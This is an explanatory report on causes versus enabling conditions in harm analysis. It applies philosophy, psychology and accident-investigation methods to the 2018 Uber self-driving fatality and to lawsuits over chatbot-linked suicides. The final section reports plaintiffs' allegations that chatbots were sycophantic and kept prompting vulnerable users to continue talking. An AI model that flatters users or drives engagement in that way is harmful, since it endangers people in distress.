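# Enabling Situations and Proximate Mechanisms in AI Threat Models and Incident Attribution

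## Causes, conditions and the question to be tested

Harm usually has both direct causes and background causes that make it possible or likely. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because its software mistook the person for something else. The misclassification is a direct cause. The company's decision to send the car out with one safety operator instead of two is a background cause. It injures nobody on its own, but it leaves fewer people watching the road. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) encounter both kinds of cause whenever they write up an incident, describe a threat that has not yet materialised or test a new model. They may be giving too much of their attention to direct causes. Finding out whether they are first requires a fairly careful distinction between the two kinds.

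Suppose a worker drops a lit match in a timber warehouse. The timber is dry after a hot summer, the building has no sprinkler, and it burns down. The *proximate mechanism* is the last causal step or steps that directly produce a harm, in this case the match flame setting light to the wood. An *enabling condition* is a standing circumstance that makes the harm possible or more likely but does not produce it by itself, such as the dry timber or the missing sprinkler. The *enabling situation* is the set of enabling conditions present when the harm occurs.

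The word "proximate" has a different meaning in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that criminal and tort law conventionally divide causation into two requirements, "cause in fact" and "proximate cause", the second of which limits how far responsibility extends. A proximate mechanism, by contrast, is only a position in a chain of events and implies nothing about who is responsible.

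### Why logic does not pick out the cause

The obvious way to find a cause is the *but-for test*, which a factor passes if the harm would not have happened without it. A warehouse that burned down would still be standing without the match, with damp timber, or with a sprinkler placed to stop the fire before it spread. The match, the dry timber and the lack of a sprinkler therefore all pass. The test can rule out irrelevant factors, such as the colour of the warehouse door, but it cannot distinguish a cause from a condition.

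John Stuart Mill (1843), in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, saw no scientific ground for distinguishing causes from conditions. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people call the eating the cause, although his death also required his bodily constitution and his state of health that day. For Mill, "the real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and people choose one of them in a "capricious manner", according to what they are discussing. He also explained why they so often choose the last one. The eating was an event, while the other conditions were states that might have lasted for years without any effect. The death followed as soon as the eating completed the set of conditions, so the eating and the death seem specially connected. Mill held that this is an illusion and that the last condition is no more closely related to the effect than the others.

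Mill had more trouble with absences. An army is surprised because its sentinel left his post, yet the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy. Mill treated such an absence as the lack of a preventing cause, and he proposed grouping all the negative conditions of an event under that one heading because listing them would take too long. This is sensible in a theory of induction, but it omits the detail needed to prevent the next surprise attack. A commander who learns only that something that would have stopped the attack was missing does not know to check the guard roster. Many of the enabling conditions in AI incidents are absences of this kind, such as a monitor that nobody switched on or a review that nobody held.

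More than a century later Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave the relation between one factor and the whole set an exact form. His example was a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit, but the match serves as well. Let *A* be the dropped match, *B* the dry timber and *C* a working sprinkler. Then *A* and *B* and not-*C* together suffice for the fire, and none of the three is redundant. They are not necessary for it, since the warehouse could have burned down in other ways, through faulty wiring or a lightning strike. The match is therefore an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Mackie took the initials and called this an INUS condition. If *X* stands for the rest of the set that contains the match, and *Y* for all the other sufficient sets, then

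fire occurs if and only if (*A* and *X*) or *Y*,

where neither *A* nor *X* is enough alone. On this account, someone who says that the match caused the fire usually makes four claims at once:

- the match is at least an INUS condition of the fire
- somebody did drop it
- the rest of its set was present
- no other sufficient set, at least none that lacks the match, was complete on that occasion

A person who disputes the finding has to attack one of the four. (Epidemiologists have a close relative of the idea in the component cause, one member of a set of factors that together suffice for a case of disease.)

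However, the definition does not distinguish the match from the other conditions. It still holds if the dry timber or the missing sprinkler takes the place of *A* and the match moves into *X*. *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1992) gives the example of an aeroplane crash. A failed guidance system and the earth's gravity stand in the same logical relation to the crash, since both were necessary for it, but no investigator reports gravity as the cause.

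*Causes, enablers, and the law* later defended a logical difference between causes and enabling conditions. It defines enabling conditions as necessary for the outcome, and causes as sufficient for it once the enabling conditions are in place. In its example, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush, Laura throws petrol, and Mary's act counts as the enabler of Laura's. This matches how people would tell the story, but the definition gives that result only when the cigarette is taken as given. If the petrol is taken as given instead, the cigarette is sufficient for the fire. The distinction therefore still depends on what is taken as given, and the definition provides no way to make that choice.

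Mackie used the term *causal field* for what people treat as given when they ask about a cause. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and then a dose of radiation can be the answer. If it means "why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", radiation cannot be the answer, because every man in the comparison received it. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether someone puts a feature into the field or counts it among the conditions, as long as they don't do both at once. An investigator who takes an AI agent's deployment as given when asking why the agent misbehaved cannot find the cause in how the company set that deployment up.

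The but-for test has another weakness when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose two huntsmen fire independently and at the same moment, and each shot is enough to kill the victim. The victim would still have died if either one had not fired, so by the test neither huntsman caused the death. Mackie accepted something close to this. He wrote that with two bullets through one heart, ordinary speakers hesitate to call either one the cause, though the pair together plainly was. This doesn't help a court, because the law has to settle each person's responsibility separately unless they acted together, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out. Some legal theorists therefore prefer the NESS test, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of *some* set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each shot is a necessary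 element of a sufficient set that leaves out the other shot, so both huntsmen count as causes. However, the test relies on generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, and critics reply that reliable ones hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. The test is much harder to apply to disease, and harder still to apply to human decisions.

Another of Mackie's cases, which he took from earlier writers on historical explanation, bears more directly on enabling conditions. Smith and Jones commit a crime. Had they not done so, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. Their act still caused the crime, because that is how the crime actually came about. But removing Smith and Jones would not have prevented it, and Mackie remarks in passing that one might call the organisation's existence a "deeper cause". An accurate account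 of a proximate mechanism can be nearly useless for prevention if other mechanisms would readily take its place.

### How people choose one cause all the same

People often agree on which condition to call the cause. The classic account is *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, first published in 1959. Summers (2018) draws two principles from it in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. Under the abnormality principle, people pick as the cause whatever departs from the ordinary course of things. Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires, but an oxygen leak can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes special precautions to exclude oxygen. An abnormal absence can also be a cause, as when lack of rain makes a crop fail. Under the choice principle, a free and deliberate human act has a special status. If someone knowingly exploits a situation that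 an earlier event created, people trace the harm back to that person and no further.

The choice principle can hide the earlier conditions that made a harm possible. In an example from the older Stanford entry, someone wrongly blocks a footpath and forces a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips in, the obstruction looks like the cause. If a passer-by throws the walker in, the passer-by looks like the cause, even though the obstruction is still the reason the walker was beside the canal. Deliberate misuse of an AI system has the same structure, so accounts of it are likely to focus on the misuser.

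Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary English. Other legal scholars have harshly criticized judges who appeal to common sense about causation, and Jane Stapleton has called common sense an "empty slogan" in this context. Summers argues that later experiments support both principles. The experiments also narrow the first principle, because "abnormal" can mean several things.

Cheng and Novick tested whether it means rare. In their model people compare how often an effect occurs with a factor present and how often it occurs with the factor absent:

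Δ*p* = *p*(effect, given the factor) − *p*(effect, given no factor)

People compare how likely the effect is with and without a factor across a *focal set*, the cases they have in mind when they ask the question. If the difference is noticeable, the factor is a cause. If the factor is present in every case in the set, there are no cases without it to compare. People then treat it as an enabling condition if they know it makes a difference elsewhere, and as irrelevant if it does not.

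The experiment used stories about plants. In one, a farmer has five cornfields. Corn matures in the four with virgin soil and fails in the fifth, where earlier farming has used up the nutrients. The contrast for nutrients is 4/4 − 0/1 = 1. All five fields get sun and water, so those factors have no contrast. In a parallel story about dandelions, sunlight varied and the soil did not. Participants classified each factor as a cause, an enabling condition, irrelevant or an inhibitor. They chose nutrients as the cause for the corn and sunlight as the cause for the dandelions, and classified the factors that never varied as enabling conditions. Cheng and Novick also ran versions in which few of the fields were good instead of many. The results did not change, which is strong evidence against reading abnormality as rarity. A common factor can be a cause as long as it varies within the set of cases.

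This result matters for safety work because some of the most important conditions are constant. If no company in an industry runs a certain kind of monitoring, every incident in that industry happens without it, and an observer who compares only those incidents will treat its absence as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, and not as a cause.

Covariation does not fully explain causal judgments. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, while professors are not but regularly do, despite repeated e-mails. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an urgent message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.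 Rarity cannot account for the gap, because the two acts contributed equally and both groups habitually take pens, but only the professor broke a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that people judge normality by a blend of what usually happens and what ought to happen, and mainly imagine alternatives to things that depart from it. Others suspect that people first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause. On either view, the rule affects which act people call the cause.

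Hitchcock and Knobe go on to defend the habit, and their defence is the best argument for not worrying about selective accounts of harm. A student who fails a test could think that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the second thought is useful to her. They argue that causal structure contains every factor someone could change, and that ordinary causal judgement picks out the ones someone *should* change. If that holds generally, people who focus on mechanisms may simply be focusing on the factors that should be changed.

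It holds only as far as the norms are good. In the pen story, the e-mails had already failed several times, and a locked drawer would probably have worked better than another reminder. But no rule required a locked drawer, so its absence was not abnormal and hardly anyone would name it as the cause. New technologies have few settled rules, so an omission that nobody has yet forbidden will tend to look like background. What should be changed also depends on who is asking. The owner of the warehouse can fit a sprinkler, while a town council can require sprinklers everywhere but can do little about the occasional careless worker. Likewise, the developer of an AI model can retrain it, while a hospital that buys the model can mostly change only how its staff use it. The selected cause therefore varies with what people take as normal and with who can act.

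### Three instruments and three tests

Companies, researchers and governments rely on three kinds of instrument for much of what they know about harm from AI. *Risk frameworks* set out how serious harm could come about and what a developer or government intends to do about it. Some also cover structural risk, which arises from incentives and relations between actors rather than from one actor's malice or error. *Incident databases* collect records of past harms and near misses. *Dangerous-capability evaluations* test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Each involves a choice of causal field, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

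All of them have to select. An incident record that was complete in Mill's sense would include gravity and the invention of the transistor, and nobody would read it. So it is no objection to an instrument that it leaves conditions out. The charge of over-focus on proximate mechanisms needs more than that, and it comes apart into three tests:

1. *Omission.* Does the instrument leave enabling conditions out?
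2. *Weight.* Do the omitted conditions explain much of the harm?
3. *Prevention.* Would recording them change what gets prevented?

Omission is the easiest to check, by reading the forms, categories and thresholds. But if a database has no field for conditions, its free text may still describe many of them, where readers can find them but can't easily count them.

Judging a condition's weight requires causal reasoning about particular harms. The but-for test is a start, but it can fail when several causes were each sufficient. Accident investigators have also developed ways to trace an event back to latent conditions, meaning weaknesses in design, management or regulation that existed beforehand. In a collection that contains only harms, the probability of harm is 1 whether a given condition was present or absent, so Cheng and Novick's contrast is always zero or undefined. Estimating a condition's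 contribution from counts therefore requires a comparison with cases in which no harm occurred, however large the database is.

The prevention test is the most demanding, and probably the one that critics of mechanism-centred work most often skip. A record of a condition can prevent harm only if someone reads it, can change the condition, and was not already going to change it. A condition can matter a great deal and still fail this test, because everyone already knows about it and nobody can change it. Sometimes removing the mechanism is enough to prevent the harm, because nothing would replace it. For each kind of harm, the answer depends on whether stopping this route would in fact have stopped the harm, or whether another would have taken its place, as with Smith and Jones.

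## The Uber crash of 2018 examined by eight accident methods

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Few AI-related harms are documented in this much detail, so the crash is a good case for comparing the findings of different accident methods.

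### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on an established test route, on a dry road with street lighting. One operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, from a median. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, but also signs that prohibited crossing.

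The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
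| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
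| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It treated anything it could not identify as stationary, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. So as she walked into the car's path, the software kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane.

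The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system waited one second before braking, to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it did not warn her during that second. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently.

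The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted system for detecting pedestrians and braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

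Vasquez was looking down for most of those six seconds. Her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked in that direction for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction at that point. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

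### What Uber and Arizona had set up beforehand

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, with a tablet to make recording easier, which freed staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Cheng and Novick's experiments suggest that people can easily see a factor as a cause when it varies between the cases they compare. Because the number of operators varied between companies, people could easily see Uber's use of a single operator as a cause of the crash.

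Uber had also installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators on video breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The testing group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

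Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Uber did not have to submit an application or a safety plan. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time the NTSB finished its investigation, compared with 62 that held permits to test in California.

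All of these were latent conditions that let a local error, a few seconds of looking at the wrong thing, become an accident.

### Why the operator came first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It also listed five contributing factors. Three concerned Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way of dealing with their complacency about the automation. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other two were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The statement covers the misclassifications and the delayed braking only implicitly, as matters that a better risk assessment might have dealt with.

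The but-for test does not produce this order, because several factors pass it. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the crash. Uber reran the crash in simulation with later software, which recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The car also would not have hit Herzberg if she had walked to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The evidence for some of the background factors is about as good as the evidence against Vasquez.

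The NTSB did not explicitly say why it ranked one factor first, but its analysis suggests a reason. It treated the automated system as experimental and expected such a system to fail. In Mackie's terms, it put the software's failures into the causal field, the things an investigator takes as given. That left it to explain why the main safeguard against those failures, which by then was Vasquez, did not work.

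Rules probably mattered too, because people tend to pick out the rule-breaker as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe found this with the professor who took a pen. Uber's policy prohibited phones and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video, but no rule required a second operator, and switching off the Volvo's braking broke no federal standard. Institutional habit may have had the same effect. In its Senate testimony on the Tempe investigation, the NTSB linked the large majority of American road deaths directly to human error.

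The ranking is defensible. Vasquez knew the rule, had three weeks of training, and at one point on the same trip looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which is a much worse lapse than a wandering mind.

But the ranking is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own finding that prolonged distraction is "a typical effect of automation complacency". People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. If the job tends to produce inattention, replacing her with another operator would have removed only part of the risk. The 18 other violations are further evidence that the job has this effect, though we can't calculate a rate from them because Uber mostly checked the video after someone had reported a problem. The situation resembles Mackie's story of Smith and Jones, whose criminal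 organisation had other members ready to take their place. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, and another of them might well have eventually looked away at a dangerous moment.

The ranking had little effect on the remedies. The NTSB made six recommendations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. All six concern safety plans, applications and oversight, and none concerns the conduct of an individual operator. An investigator can give the proximate mechanism the most prominence and still direct every recommendation at the enabling conditions.

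In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the car's operator, for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

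The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had limited control over the car's behaviour, and Uber's design made her the last defence but gave her no warning during the second in which the car held off braking. But she could have braked at any time, and she alone controlled where she looked, unless one takes the research on complacency to show that nobody can sustain the attention the job required for an eight-hour shift.

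### Four methods step by step

The NTSB wrote its findings as a narrative with a list of causes. Other investigators use formal methods that prescribe where to look and how to connect what they find. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applied eight of these methods to the Tempe crash to find one for a possible British agency that would investigate road collisions, as similar agencies already do for air, rail and sea.

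Fault tree analysis is the oldest of the eight and dates from Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s. The analyst writes the accident at the top as the "top event", lists what could have produced it, and then does the same for each item on the list. An AND gate joins causes that were all needed, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Boolean algebra then reduces the tree to *cut sets*, which are combinations of basic failures that together bring about the top event. A cut set with nothing redundant in it is much the same thing as one of Mackie's sufficient sets. At the top of the tree, Stanton and colleagues had

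collision = *P* and *B* and *D*,

where *P* is the pedestrian crossing at that point, *B* is the failure of emergency braking and *D* is the driver intervening too late. Under *D* they put the phone, the tablet and the lack of a warning. Under the phone they put long repetitive shifts, being alone in the car, and complacency. So a fault tree can reach quite far into the background. But the accident had already happened, so they used only AND gates, and an AND gate implies that each item below it was necessary. That is plausible for *P*, *B* and *D*. It is much less plausible for a small, unlit sign, which someone set on a direct route might have ignored at any size.

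The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model around 1990. In it, an organisation's defences are slices of cheese with holes in them. The holes are either latent conditions or active failures, which are errors or violations by people in direct contact with the work. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. In Tempe, Uber had entirely removed two slices, the second operator and the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

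The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann developed for aviation in 2001, turns the model from a picture into a usable method. The analyst sorts each failure in the accident report into fixed categories on four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. For Tempe, Stanton and colleagues classed the streaming as a routine violation and Herzberg's choice of crossing point as a decision error. The preconditions included the brick path, the disabled Volvo system and the misclassification. Under supervision they listed the driver's excessive workload, and under organisational influences Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme. Fixed categories make it easier to compare many accidents, but the standard version has no level above the organisation and so no category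 for Arizona's light oversight.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, introduced the AcciMap in 1997 to cover those higher levels. The analyst first draws an Actor Map, which places everyone and everything that could have influenced the accident on levels running from equipment up to government. The analyst then asks what each actor did or failed to do, writes the answers in boxes on the same levels, and draws arrows to show which led to which.

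Stanton and colleagues identified 19 actors in this crash, including the road, the median and the bicycle. From these they derived 39 decisions, actions and events. The upper part of their diagram includes events that the NTSB's list of causes leaves out. Uber had planned to test in California but argued that it needed no permit, because a driver would be in the car. California disagreed and revoked the registrations of Uber's vehicles. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, probably in the hope of economic growth. Arizona's weak oversight therefore helped to attract the testing.

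Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), published in 2004, each level of a system imposes constraints on the level below and receives feedback from it. Accidents happen when constraints are missing or unenforced. Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. The analyst models the levels, identifies the hazards and draws the control structure. The analyst then checks each level for unenforced constraints, badly executed control actions, and missing or inadequate feedback, and bases remedies on the flaws found.

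In the CAST analysis by Stanton and colleagues, Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its braking system, governments had no rules for safe testing, and Uber's training did not guard against phone use. They concluded that failures occurred at every level and were mainly failures of control rather than feedback. The NTSB's final report gives good grounds to doubt that control was the main problem, because it describes three failures of feedback: Uber hardly ever looked at the video from the cameras pointed at its operators, Arizona received no safety plans, and NHTSA did not evaluate the plans it received.

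### How the eight methods compared

The other four methods matter less for enabling conditions. A bow-tie diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, with its causes and the failed defences on the left and the consequences on the right. Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) gives each actor a row on a timeline. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) identifies ordinary variations in performance that combine badly. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents tasks, people and information as networks and marks the points that worked poorly.

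Stanton and colleagues compared the methods on four groups of criteria. They assessed how many of six system levels each method covers, from equipment up to government policy, and how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent, such as multiple actors, feedback between levels, and gradual migration from safe to unsafe practice. They also judged each method on seven methodological qualities, including evidence of reliability and validity, and six practical ones, such as ease of use and training time.

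| Method | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) | What the analysis of the crash contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | 39 linked decisions, actions and events, up to missing international standards |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | Control flaws at every level, including Volvo's permission to disable its braking |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | Weak points in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 social nodes |
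| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | Three joint causes, traced down to shift design and complacency |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Failures sorted from unsafe acts up to Uber's management |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | A timeline from leaving the garage to the emergency call |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Abnormal performance in 7 of 13 functions |
| Bow-tie | 3 | 4 | Six threats and the defences that failed against them |

AcciMap came out best overall and was recommended for road investigations. All eight analyses include the disabled braking, and most also include the phone and the trouble with classification. The methods differ mostly in how far up the system they prompt the analyst to look. An investigator using a bow-tie diagram could add Arizona's governor, but nothing in the procedure would suggest it. This is fairly direct evidence on the omission test, because it shows that the form of an analysis can affect which conditions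 are recorded even when the analysts and the accident stay the same.

The recommendation of AcciMap itself deserves more caution. The system levels and the seven principles both come from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues admitted that its good showing on the principles was perhaps unsurprising. They also scored the methods themselves, and Stanton (2019), in the policymakers' edition of *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, describes the raters as only three human factors experts. In their favour, they did not rank EAST first, although Stanton helped create it. How reliably different analysts would draw the same AcciMap is a separate problem.

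A more serious limit is the evidence they had. The final report did not yet exist, so they relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and on news coverage, and some of what they wrote was wrong:

- They described the road as unlit. NTSB investigators visited at night and found that the streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her.
- They merged two braking systems into one. In their account Uber's software called for emergency braking and got no response because engineers had disabled it to avoid an erratic ride. In fact Uber's software held back its own braking because of worries about false alarms, and the Volvo system was off for other reasons.
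- They said that Uber had no technical guidance on testing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published guidelines for on-road testing in 2015, which covered the training and oversight of operators.

Stanton argued that new details were unlikely to change the comparison of methods. That is probably right about the number of levels each method covers, but it is less true of the findings about the crash, because analysts prompted to fill in every level will use poor information if that is all they have. None of the 39 items mentions the unwatched video or the missing safety plan, both central to the NTSB's account. The AcciMap includes shifts with one driver, but not that there had recently been two. The change from two drivers to one is a case of migration from safe to unsafe practice, the only one of the seven principles that AcciMap cannot represent.

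The same strengths and weaknesses appear in their 21 recommendations, which cover all eight levels of an extended AcciMap. Several are sensible and specific, such as using two drivers who swap tasks and leaving the car's own safety systems on. But ten are for standards, laws, permits or enforcement, either for vehicle automation in general or for on-road testing, and these repeat similar proposals at different levels. Another is for better highway lighting, though the final report gives little reason to think this would have helped. None includes monitoring the operator's attention.

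An AcciMap also does not show how much each condition contributed to the crash. The governor's encouragement and the streaming phone each get one box, and the arrows are unweighted. A long list of conditions addresses the criticism that an analysis leaves conditions out, but a regulator cannot tell from it which condition to deal with first.

### Macrae's analysis of the fuller record

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, re-examined the crash with much better material, using 48 documents, including the NTSB's investigation files, Uber's own papers and in-depth news reports. He labelled every relevant aspect of the event in each document, then repeatedly compared and merged the labels until a small number of concepts covered them all. This method, which social scientists call constant comparative analysis, does not start with fixed levels as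 an AcciMap does.

He identified five domains of risk, only one of which concerns the technology itself. His SOTEC framework covers structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural risks.

The wider reading also revealed conditions that Stanton and colleagues had missed. Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed any defined set of track tests. Operators and other staff who saw a safety problem had no power to halt testing. Uber had disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations, and news reports described pressure on drivers to maximise their miles. Macrae also cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. With so small a margin, many minor changes would pass the but-for test, which is another reason not to infer much from a factor passing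 it.

Macrae built SOTEC from a single crash and deliberately drew on existing theories of how organisations fail, so it is not independent evidence that organisational conditions matter more than technical faults. One crash also cannot establish how often any of these conditions leads to harm. Test cars with single operators had driven this route safely many times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times in all.

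### What changed afterwards

The prevention test is whether knowledge of the conditions led anyone to change them. Uber made many changes when it resumed public testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. It also stopped delaying emergency braking. The Volvo's own braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority. Uber had therefore removed the technical obstacle that had justified switching it off within nine months. Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks.

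These changes could well have prevented a similar crash, but there is no good way to measure their effect, because Uber made them all at once and drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

State governments responded unevenly. Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. It calls for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 miles per hour. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and any other developer could still test there with one operator and no safety plan.

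## Chatbots and suicide examined by epidemiology

An AcciMap does not show how much each condition contributes to a harm. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease and death in populations, have methods for estimating this. The lawsuits over suicides that followed long chatbot use are a hard test of these methods. The families and the companies disagree about what caused each death, and no single death can show whether chatbots have changed the number of suicides.

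### What the families and the companies say

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the companion app Character.AI, alleging that the app was a defective product and had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) summarises the court record. The defendants, who included Google, argued mainly that the constitutional protection of speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

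The parties settled before trial, and Garcia's side permanently withdrew the case on 15 October 2026, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company had significant revenue problems as well as lawsuits.

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they called his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. They alleged, for example, that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

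OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. In its filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also said that his misuse of the product had contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". It also blamed other people's failure to respond to his distress. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the family's complaint had used selective portions of his chats.

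The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought the Raine case and 11 others together in February 2026. The petition for that order covered eight cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers listed the features they blame in all eight:

- a memory that stores intimate details
- humanlike mannerisms
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree
- constant prompting to continue the conversation
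- availability at any hour

Five of those eight cases concern deaths, two of them of minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

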